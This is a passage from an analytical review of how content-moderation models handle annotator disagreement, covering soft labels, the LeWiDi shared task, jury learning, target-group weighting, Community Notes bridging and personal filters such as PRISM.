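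The same thing happened with abuse of chatbots, where three of the four baselines scored exactly what a constant answer of "not abusive" would score. The fourth, RoBERTa with majority labels, beat soft labels on macro-F1 by 12 points. Muscato and colleagues attribute this to higher agreement among the annotators. However, the soft-label model's reported accuracy of 85.1% and macro-F1 of 49 can't both be right. A constant answer gets 82.1% accuracy, so the model must have correctly flagged at least 3% of all the conversations, and that alone would raise its macro-F1 to about 60.

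The irony and stance results are more informative because most of those baselines had learned something. Soft labels improved macro-F1 on these tasks by about 2 to 4 points over the better baseline, but usually lowered accuracy somewhat. On the stance test, RoBERTa classified 81 of 139 articles correctly with soft labels and 82 with the ensemble.

*Embracing Diversity*, by Muscato and colleagues, reports a similar gain on the same collection of articles. RoBERTa's macro-F1 rose from 57.2 with majority labels to 61.9 with soft labels, and its correct answers rose from 78 to 84 out of 139. A difference of six articles could easily be due to chance. The majority-label version of RoBERTa also scored almost 12 points higher in this paper than in the other one, so ordinary differences in training can change scores by more than this gain.

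### A closer match to the annotators

Soft labels are mainly meant to capture how annotators' judgments are distributed, rather than to match the majority label. Muscato and colleagues also report that soft labels gave a lower Jensen-Shannon divergence from the annotators than the baselines did in all eight comparisons. On the news articles, for example, the divergence was 0.06 to 0.09 with soft labels and 0.21 to 0.30 with the baselines. This advantage is plausible, since training on soft labels directly rewards a close match.

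The Gab figures are hard to believe, though. The two ensembles gave every post the same label with almost the same average confidence, 95.4% and 94.9%, yet their reported divergences are 0.264 and 0.567. If each post has three labels, a model that gives every post a 95% chance of being "not hateful" can't have an average divergence above about 0.17 on this test set, however the votes divide within each majority.

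The constant model's divergence would probably be much lower on Gab, because most posts there are plainly not hateful. Suppose that annotators unanimously label 80% of posts "not hateful" and 2.5% "hateful", and split two to one on the rest, with the majority choosing "not hateful" for 11.5% of posts and "hateful" for 6%. The constant model would then score between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on how the developer converts votes into soft labels. The soft-label models scored about 0.05. These proportions are invented, but they show that a low divergence on Gab is weak evidence that a model can identify which posts divide people.

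Calibration error can be a misleading measure of models trained on soft labels. In *Embracing Diversity*, RoBERTa's calibration error was 0.12 with soft labels and 0.04 with majority labels. The soft-label model matched the majority label about 60% of the time but was only 49% confident on average. This may be a sign that the method worked, because a model that recognises disagreement should be less confident than its match with the majority would justify. A model can also fail and still have a low calibration error. The soft-label models that Muscato and colleagues trained on other language models' labels gave every article the same answer, yet their error after adjustment was only 0.05.

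### Predicting individual annotators

The Learning With Disagreements shared task is a broader test, a competition in which teams train on the same data and the organisers score their predictions on new texts. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which teams could predict how annotators would divide, what each annotator would answer, or both. The organisers also entered a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer from the training data.

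| What annotators judged | Error of the best system | Error of the most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply is ironic | 28.9% of labels | 31.6% of labels |
| How sarcastic a response is, from 1 to 6 | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 0.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 12.4% | 34.5% |

Overall, a baseline that predicts the most frequent answer ranked fifth among the 11 entries for predicting individuals. On irony, only the winning system was significantly better than this baseline. The irony collection covers nine languages and has 506 annotators, with about five labels per exchange. The last two collections have four annotators, who all labelled the same 500 items. The leading systems on those collections also used the annotators' written explanations for their labels. Models can evidently learn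 how a few people label when those people supply detailed information, but they struggle with hundreds of people who supply less.

The best system's predictions of how annotators would divide on irony were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Some of that error is unavoidable with only five labels per text. The three leading systems for this task predicted each annotator's answer and then combined the predictions, which supports the perspectivist idea that modelling individuals helps to describe the group.

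The competition included no hate speech. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge, the competition did not test predictions for new people. A platform would need such predictions for nearly all of its users.

### Asking a language model for the split

Prompting could avoid this problem, since a model can estimate a population's judgements without labels from its members. Ni and colleagues asked models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters what proportion of annotators would choose a given label. They used five classification tasks, including detecting hate speech on Gab, and compared the models' answers with those of two small encoders trained on thousands of human labels.

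On 1,000 random Gab posts, the better encoder's estimates were off by an average of 11.5 percentage points, and the best prompted model's by 13.5. An encoder was also closer on three of the other four tasks, the exception being people's preferences between chatbot answers.

The prompted models did better than the encoders on 200 Gab posts that divided annotators fairly evenly, with a minority of between a third and a half. The best prompted model was off by 17.0 points, compared with about 25 for the encoders. But answering "50%" for all of these posts would be off by at most 16.7 points. Nobody would know in advance which posts would be this divisive, but the comparison suggests that the models could predict little about how a divisive post would divide people.

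Models trained to reason on problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics, beat comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons on the divisive texts. In 85% of a small sample of cases, the reasoning models focused on the written guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way. Chat models instead considered people's different backgrounds, and prompting these models to think step by step improved their estimates. Increasing model size improved predictions of the majority label more reliably than predictions of disagreement.

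Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, found crude failures in four small models. When asked for probabilities, the models kept returning splits such as 90/10 and 80/20. When asked for each annotator's label, they often gave every annotator the same one. On 168 tweets about Brexit, telling one model to consider the perspectives of Muslim immigrants and others raised its macro-F1 from 47.2 to 64.9. Without that instruction, the model had in effect answered "no" every time, which gave the same accuracy (89.3%) but the lower macro-F1. The instruction no longer helped when the prompt also told the model to act as an expert.

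All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may give better estimates.

### Whom the models predict worst

A model could perform well on average but predict poorly for the people who disagree most with others. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, using 46 English datasets, several of them about hate speech or abuse. They tested 15 algorithms, including models with a separate output layer for each annotator. They measured each annotator's disagreement as the average share of other annotators who chose a different label for the same text.

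Models predicted labels less accurately for people with higher disagreement scores. Each standard deviation increase in the score raised the squared error by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, that is 2.5 more mistakes per 100 labels. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms. Predictions were not significantly worse for people who had supplied fewer labels.

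These models are therefore worst at predicting people with minority opinions. Lowmanstone and colleagues did not test whether those people also belong to social minorities, but some will if members of a social minority share a dissenting view. In the earlier example, the average member of B would disagree with about 69% of other annotators about the divisive posts, compared with about 31% for the average member of A. This pattern suggests that B's members would get the worst predictions, even though perspective-aware models should help them most. The models could still represent B better than a majority vote does.

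However, not everyone with a high score holds a minority view. Someone who clicks at random will also often disagree with others, and no model could predict their answers. Inconsistent labelling could therefore account for part of the effect.

### Do demographics help?

A model that predicts dissenters badly might improve if it is told their age, gender or ethnicity. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. The baseline model had an output layer for each person. The researchers added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation and, as a control, tried random groups of the same sizes.

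The real groups gave no significant improvement over the original model or the random groups. For women, macro-F1 was 62.2 without group information, 62.3 with it and 62.4 with random groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6.

The ecological fallacy in the title is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes its members. If 40% of one group and 30% of another would call a comment toxic, the best guess for any member of either group is still "not toxic". Demographics can therefore affect the overall split of labels without helping to predict any one person's label.

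The test was also demanding because the model already had about 22 labels from each person. Group information might help more when a model has no other information about someone or, as Orlikowski and colleagues expect, when the texts concern the groups in question. Scores for non-binary annotators were lower, at 56 to 58, but the sample had only 23 such people. The researchers also warn against comparing groups, because different groups mostly labelled different comments.

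Perspectivists can reply that they don't need demographics if they model each person's labels. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) supports this. Training language models with annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions, whereas training on individuals' labels improved them by a relatively large margin. The winners of the shared task likewise found that examples of a person's earlier labels helped greatly and demographics hardly at all, though another team benefited from information about nationality and ethnicity.

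This answers the objection for annotators but not for the public. Most people whose posts a platform moderates will never label anything for it, so the developer must choose annotators to represent them. Demographics may still matter for that choice, even if they add little to predictions about people whose labels the developer already has. Earlier research on racist beliefs and support for free speech suggests that the developer may also need to know annotators' attitudes.

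### The cost of many labels

Modelling disagreement requires several labels for each text. The Gab collection has about 87,000 labels, or roughly three per post, which is too few for precise soft labels. If 26% of people find a post hateful, the standard error of a panel's estimate is 25 percentage points with three annotators, 10 with 20 and 4 with 100. Twenty labels for every Gab post would total more than 550,000. A developer could save money by using large panels only for the texts that test the model, where noisy labels make it hard to tell good predictions from bad ones.

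The finding about people who supply few labels suggests that extra labels from the same person may add little. If so, a project could recruit more people and ask each for fewer labels. But Lowmanstone and colleagues compared people who happened to supply different numbers of labels, and did not remove anyone's labels to test the effect. A person's own labels may still be useful, since having some may matter much more than having many.

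Xu and Jurgens add that these models need more computing power and make it harder to decide which labels to filter out. A written rule with one label per text needs less computing power and makes filtering easier, so perspective-aware models have to offer a benefit that justifies the extra computation and work.

### The privacy of annotators

Disaggregated labels also record what particular people think about race, religion or politics. Replacing names with ID numbers gives limited protection if the data describe each person in detail. The irony dataset in the shared task lists gender, age, ethnicity and six other attributes for its annotators. Among 506 people, such a combination could identify someone, most easily a member of a small group.

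Xu and Jurgens warn that demographic data can also lead a model to misrepresent people, because predictions for a sparsely sampled group may reflect stereotypes. Keeping labels but not demographics reduces these risks but prevents anyone from checking how well the model predicts each group. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that predictions need not be much worse for people who withhold their ratings. If so, privacy-conscious people could share less, but a model may also be able to infer someone's opinions from very few answers.

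### No evidence on polarisation

None of these studies shows that perspective-aware models reduce polarisation. *Bridging the Gap* presents such models as necessary for reducing it, but its experiments compare predicted labels with human ones and involve no users. A model can match annotators more closely without changing what users see, and users who see different decisions may not feel differently about their opponents.

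The closest evidence comes from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where adding posts that a model predicted both parties would value had no significant effect on its own. A platform could instead use such predictions to show each group the posts that its own members find acceptable, which might keep the groups further apart.

A direct test would randomly assign users to moderation based on majority labels or on a perspective-aware model, then measure their feelings about the other side and their views on the issues. Researchers would also have to specify how predicted disagreement determines whether a post is removed, because two platforms could use the same predictions and remove different posts.

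## Whose view counts when a decision must be made

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60% of people would find a post hateful and 40% would not. The platform still has to decide whether to remove the post. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, point out that this prediction settles the question only if the aim is always to satisfy the most people. Otherwise, someone has to choose whose judgement counts and how much weight it gets.

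The table compares four rules for deciding whose view counts, using the earlier post that 10% of group A and 90% of group B find hateful. Group B makes up 20% of users, and the post is about them.

| Rule | How it works | Result for the post | Who is likely to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | The platform chooses the mix of jurors, and their majority decides | Depends on B's share of the seats | Groups with few seats |
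| Target weighting | Votes from the people a post targets count extra | Comes down if B's votes count more than four times as much as A's | Authors whose posts offend the target but few other people |
| Bridging | The platform acts only if people who usually disagree both support it | Stays up, because most of A sees no hate | Whoever wants the platform to act |
| Personal filters | Each user decides what to hide | Most of A sees it and most of B doesn't | The people a post attacks, because others still see it |

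### Choosing a jury

Jury learning starts with a model that predicts how each annotator would judge a new post. These predictions tend to be least accurate for dissenters, which limits every decision rule that relies on them. The platform then specifies the make-up of a jury, typically of 12 seats, by traits such as gender, race or political affiliation. The system draws annotators who match, predicts their votes and takes the majority. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median jury's verdict, along with how often the juries disagreed.

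If a share *b* of the jurors come from B, the expected share of "hateful" votes is

(1 − *b*) × 10% + *b* × 90%.

The figure is 26% when B has one fifth of the seats, 50% when it has half and 70% when it has three quarters. The predictions about A and B are the same each time, so the choice of jury determines the outcome.

Increasing a group's representation may therefore leave the decision unchanged. Doubling B's share of the seats from 20% to 40% raises the expected vote for removal to 42%, and the post still stays up. With six jurors from each group, the vote is tied about 42% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to go either way, so the platform also needs a rule for ties.

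The result also depends on how the system combines the votes. Gordon and colleagues tested their method on toxicity ratings from 0 to 4, where a jury's verdict was "toxic" if its average rating reached 1. If four jurors rate a post 3 and the other eight rate it 0, the average is exactly 1 and the verdict is "toxic", although only a third of the jury rated the post above 0. Unlike a majority vote, averaging takes account of how strongly jurors object.

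Juries can vary with the subject. A platform might keep six permanent seats and give the other six to women when a post is about sexism, or to Black jurors when it is about racism. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. In the example, if a jury had ten members of A and two of B, five seats would have to move from A to B before a majority was likely to call the post hateful. Someone whose post was removed might reasonably object more if the verdict depended on a single seat.

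Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to read some sample comments and then design juries. The proportion of non-White members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of annotators. The juries' verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones on which annotators had disagreed more than usual. But the standard classifier was a different model and would presumably have disagreed with the jury system on some comments even if the juries had matched the original pool, so the 13.6% overstates the effect of the moderators' choices by an unknown amount.

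These juries lack some of the safeguards of real ones. The predicted jurors never hear each other's arguments, and one person can choose the whole panel, whereas in an American court the two sides contest the selection. Gordon and colleagues also worry that a platform could blame the jury for the platform's own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try different compositions. This would at least make public the choice of whose views count, which ordinary majority voting hides in the recruitment of annotators.

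### Giving more weight to the people a post targets

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a post harms them, because they bear most of the harm and are likely to have the most relevant experience.

Fleisig and colleagues' system uses two models. One identifies the group or groups a post targets. The other predicts how annotators from those groups would rate the post, using their demographic details and their answers to questions about life online. If the group's predicted view differs from the majority's, a platform can send the post to a human moderator. Fleisig and colleagues do not propose giving the group's votes a fixed extra weight.

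A platform that wanted one would find that small weights do little. If each vote from B counts *w* times as much as a vote from A, the weighted share calling the post hateful is

(0.8 × 10% + 0.2*w* × 90%) / (0.8 + 0.2*w*).

Doubling B's votes raises the share from 26% to 37%. The share passes 50% only when *w* is above 4, when B has more total voting power than A. On a sharply divided post, extra weight either leaves the decision unchanged or lets the target group determine it.

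Neither the targeted group nor the majority is impartial. Some members of a religious or political group may regard any harsh criticism of it as hatred, and in the earlier research on annotators' attitudes, people with more racist beliefs rated posts hostile to Black people as less racist. People with a stake in a decision don't usually get to make it alone. Courts, for example, hear victims as witnesses but don't let them decide the verdict. Sending a disputed post to a moderator works in much the same way, and is easier to defend than multiplying votes.

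Listening to the target group can mean removing fewer posts. In the audit of reclaimed slurs, one moderation model flagged every post that community members considered a reclaimed use. Giving the community more say would have kept those posts up.

The system first has to identify the right group. On 100 posts that Fleisig and colleagues checked by hand, it named exactly the right targets 58% of the time and at least some of them 81% of the time. For roughly one post in five, it would have consulted the wrong people or nobody. They add that posts claiming one group hurts another are especially difficult. The bathroom video targets transgender women, but someone who agrees with it might say that it defends other women, so naming the target would decide much of the dispute before anyone had voted.

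Members of a group also disagree with each other, so Fleisig and colleagues predict individual ratings and how much they vary. They warn that predicted opinions are no substitute for recruiting real people from the group.

### Bridging and Community Notes

Bridging avoids having to decide in advance which groups deserve more say. The best-known example is X's Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the underlying model, which predicts the rating that person *u* will give to note *n*:

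predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The four terms are:

- μ, the general mean, or how favourably people rate notes overall
- *i*ᵤ, the rater term, which is higher for people who are generous to most notes
- *i*ₙ, the note term, or how helpful people find this note after allowing for everything else
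- *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ, the viewpoint match, which is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides

The model infers people's positions from their past ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It places people who tend to rate notes alike close together.

An invented example shows why only the note term counts. Suppose the general mean and the rater term add up to 0.3 for everyone, and raters are at +0.5 or −0.5 on the viewpoint scale. A partisan note has a viewpoint of +0.8 and a note term of 0.1. Raters on its side give it 0.3 + 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, and those on the other side give it 0.3 + 0.1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0. A second note has a neutral viewpoint and a note term of 0.4, so both sides give it 0.7. If nine out of ten raters are on the partisan note's side, its average rating is 0.72, so a simple average would favour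 it over the second note, even though its note term is only a quarter of the second note's.

Wojcik and colleagues further favoured broad support by penalising large general, rater and note terms five times as heavily as large viewpoint terms when fitting the model. The model therefore attributes a note's popularity to shared viewpoints as far as possible, and only the remaining support raises the note term. A note counts as helpful if its note term is 0.40 or above and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings.

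The older system had required 84% of raters to find a note helpful. In a survey experiment, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. Republicans found the bridging notes more helpful than the others by about ten percentage points, and Democrats by about three. The 41% may overstate the effect, because Wojcik and colleagues used the same survey to choose among several algorithms. In their next survey, with different notes, the reduction was 26%.

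### Few notes, and late ones

Because notes need broad agreement to be published, most never appear. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, by which time most of the post's eventual viewers have already seen it. Meta, which uses a similar system, publishes 6%.

Some of the rejected notes lack ratings rather than support. The penalty on the note term works roughly as if every note started with nine ratings of zero. If *k* people have rated a note and *s* is their average support, after allowing for their generosity and viewpoints, the note term is about

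*s* × *k* / (*k* + 9).

A note with an average support of 0.6 reaches the 0.40 threshold after 18 ratings, but one with 0.5 needs 36. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had failed only this test and found that about a third had enough average support but too few ratings. Many of these will never get more ratings. Among the older ones, 44% received none from eligible raters after their first day.

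Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence behind several notes that X has already published. The comparison counts support and opposition from each side separately. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have published about three quarters of the notes that X did, plus 35,945 others. But it would have published the notes they had in common a median of only 0.9 hours sooner, a small gain given the average delay of 26 hours.

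### Notes written by AI

AI systems can now write Community Notes on X, though humans still rate them. *Columbia Journalism Review* described an analysis that found eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI accounts were writing half of all notes by May 2026.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI notes more helpful. The advantage was about ten percentage points in the centre, but in one version of the analysis it was only about one point among right-leaning raters. The small advantage on the right matters in a bridging system, where a note needs support from both sides.

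X nevertheless published only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers can respond only after enough users have flagged a post, so their notes usually arrive later and collect fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51). When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. Raters were also more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary, often because the system had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim.

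AI could also predict the ratings. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes Supernotes, a method in which a language model drafts several notes and a second model picks the one that a simulated jury of varied raters would find most helpful. This combines bridging with something close to jury learning. People rated the chosen notes as more helpful than the best human-written notes.

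### What bridging leaves out

Bridging controls which notes appear but not which posts receive one. As *Community Notes* (2025) points out, it does not address bias by omission. If a few AI accounts write half the notes, their operators' choices of topic and language strongly influence what gets corrected, even if every published note has support from both sides.

The model also places everyone on a single scale. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still uses only one to avoid fitting the data too closely. If the members of a small religious minority are spread across that scale, the model does not treat them as a group, and a note could win support from both sides even if most of the minority objected to it.

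Bridging is harder to apply to removals because it needs a default for cases where the two sides disagree, which will be most cases on a contested question. If the platform removes a post only when both sides want it gone, the example post stays up and B loses. If it keeps a post only when both sides accept it, the post comes down and A loses. The choice of default therefore largely determines whose view prevails, as the choice of jurors does in jury learning.

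### Letting users set their own filters

A platform can avoid some of these disputes by letting each user decide what to hide. In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026) propose PRISM, a system that learns a user's tolerance for ten features of a post, such as insults, dehumanising language and violence. For each new post, a "manager" model consults one or more of three others, which play a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist. If they disagree, another model can simulate the user's reaction. A final model then decides whether to hide the post.

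The researchers tested PRISM on 1,702 judgements by 100 annotators. Its macro-F1 was 81.5, compared with 61.8 for one filter applied to everyone and 74.5 for a single model given the user's preferences. But BERTweet, an older classifier given no personal information, scored 80.5 on the same collection in another study. The two tests may not have used the same labels, so the one-point difference is weak evidence on whether personalisation is worth the effort.

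PRISM also hid too much. It caught 750 of the 752 posts that annotators considered hateful, but it hid 311 of the 950 they considered acceptable, or about a third. Gajewska and colleagues defend this by arguing that seeing unwanted hate usually does more harm than missing a harmless post. Some users would disagree, and a personal filter should let them choose a different balance.

The way PRISM learns could make this worse. When a user hides a post, the published procedure lowers the user's limit for every feature on which the post scored below that limit. Suppose someone who has rated 20 posts has limits of 0.6 for both violence and insults, and hides a post that scores 0.9 for violence and 0 for insults. The limit for violence doesn't move, but the limit for insults falls to 0.44, so the filter becomes stricter about insults even though the post contained none.

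Personal filters also shift work onto the people who receive the most abuse, because they have to read and label it to train the filter. Gajewska and colleagues suggest that the platform should keep responsibility for basic safety, and that users could avoid this work by subscribing to filters designed by civil society organisations they trust. These filters still wouldn't stop anyone else from seeing a post, so the woman in the bathroom video could hide it from her own feed while thousands of other people watched it.

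### Separate public spheres

If everyone sees different posts, people may also lose a common subject to argue about. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas et al., 2024) contrasts today's platforms with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal of a public sphere, where people deliberate freely and try to understand each other. It warns that echo chambers limit exposure to the range of views a democracy needs.

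Personal filters could narrow an audience. If 1,000 users, 800 from A and 200 from B, each hid the example post if they found it hateful, it would remain visible to 720 members of A and 20 of B. A's share of the audience would rise from 80% to 97%. Hardly anyone from B would be left to reply, and A's members might conclude that nobody objects.

Filtering posts could reduce polarisation or increase it. In the earlier experiment on X, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt slightly warmer towards the other party. A filter that hides insults might have a similar benefit, while one that hides an opponent's arguments could leave people with a cruder idea of what the other side thinks. PRISM learns from what users hide, and a user may hide a post because it is insulting or because it argues for the other side.

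### Does counting every view give weight to prejudice?

Critics of perspectivism can accept that people disagree and still object that some views deserve no influence. If a model preserves every annotator's judgement, it also preserves the judgement of those who see nothing wrong with racism. On this view, perspectivism becomes relativism because it treats prejudice as one more perspective.

Perspectivists reply that one can predict a view without endorsing it. A pollster who forecasts that 10% of voters will support an extremist party hasn't recommended the party, and a platform may need to predict prejudiced users' reactions to a post to protect the people the post targets. Separate predictions can also make prejudice easier to find. If a post about Black people stays up only because of jurors who see little racism anywhere, a developer can discover this from the predicted votes, but not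 from a single majority label.

This defends the prediction well, but not the decision that follows. Once a platform counts the votes, a prejudiced juror has as much influence as any other. Gordon and colleagues write that if a practitioner selects racist jurors, "the resulting model will be racist". Choosing jurors by race or gender doesn't reliably prevent this, because annotators' attitudes predicted their judgements of racist posts much better than their race did. Choosing them by attitude would work better, but a platform that selects only people who consider hate speech very harmful comes close to deciding the outcome itself.

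A perspectivist therefore needs a reason for excluding certain views, and can't get one from the data. Xu and Jurgens suggest judging perspectivist models by theories of epistemic justice, which concern whether people receive the credibility they deserve. Defenders of a single standard also need such a reason when they write the rule.

### Illegal content, platform rules and personal taste

The choice of rule should depend partly on who has the authority to decide. For illegal content, that authority belongs to lawmakers and courts. A credible threat doesn't become lawful because a jury of users tolerates it, and a personal filter doesn't remove the platform's legal duties. The platform needs a written standard based on the law of the country concerned. Predicted disagreement may still help find posts whose meaning is unclear, so that a qualified person can review them.

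Platform rules leave more room for users' judgement. Consistent enforcement has the advantages described earlier when a written policy gives a clear answer. If the policy relies on a term such as "attack" or "dehumanising", a jury or a check with the targeted group can help decide what the term covers. The platform should choose the jury before it sees the case, so that it can't pick jurors to get the result it wants. Bridging is better suited to milder measures, such as adding context or moving a post up a feed, because the post remains available if the two sides never agree.

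Personal filters work best for legal posts that break no rules but that some people would rather not see, such as those with swearing or graphic news. For such posts, one user's choice does little harm to other users.

The bathroom video falls mainly under platform rules. A bridging system might add a note if the caption got a fact wrong, but whether the woman should have been in that bathroom is a question of values that a note can't settle. A jury could reach a verdict, but its make-up would probably decide the result. Meta would then have to justify the number of seats it gave transgender women.
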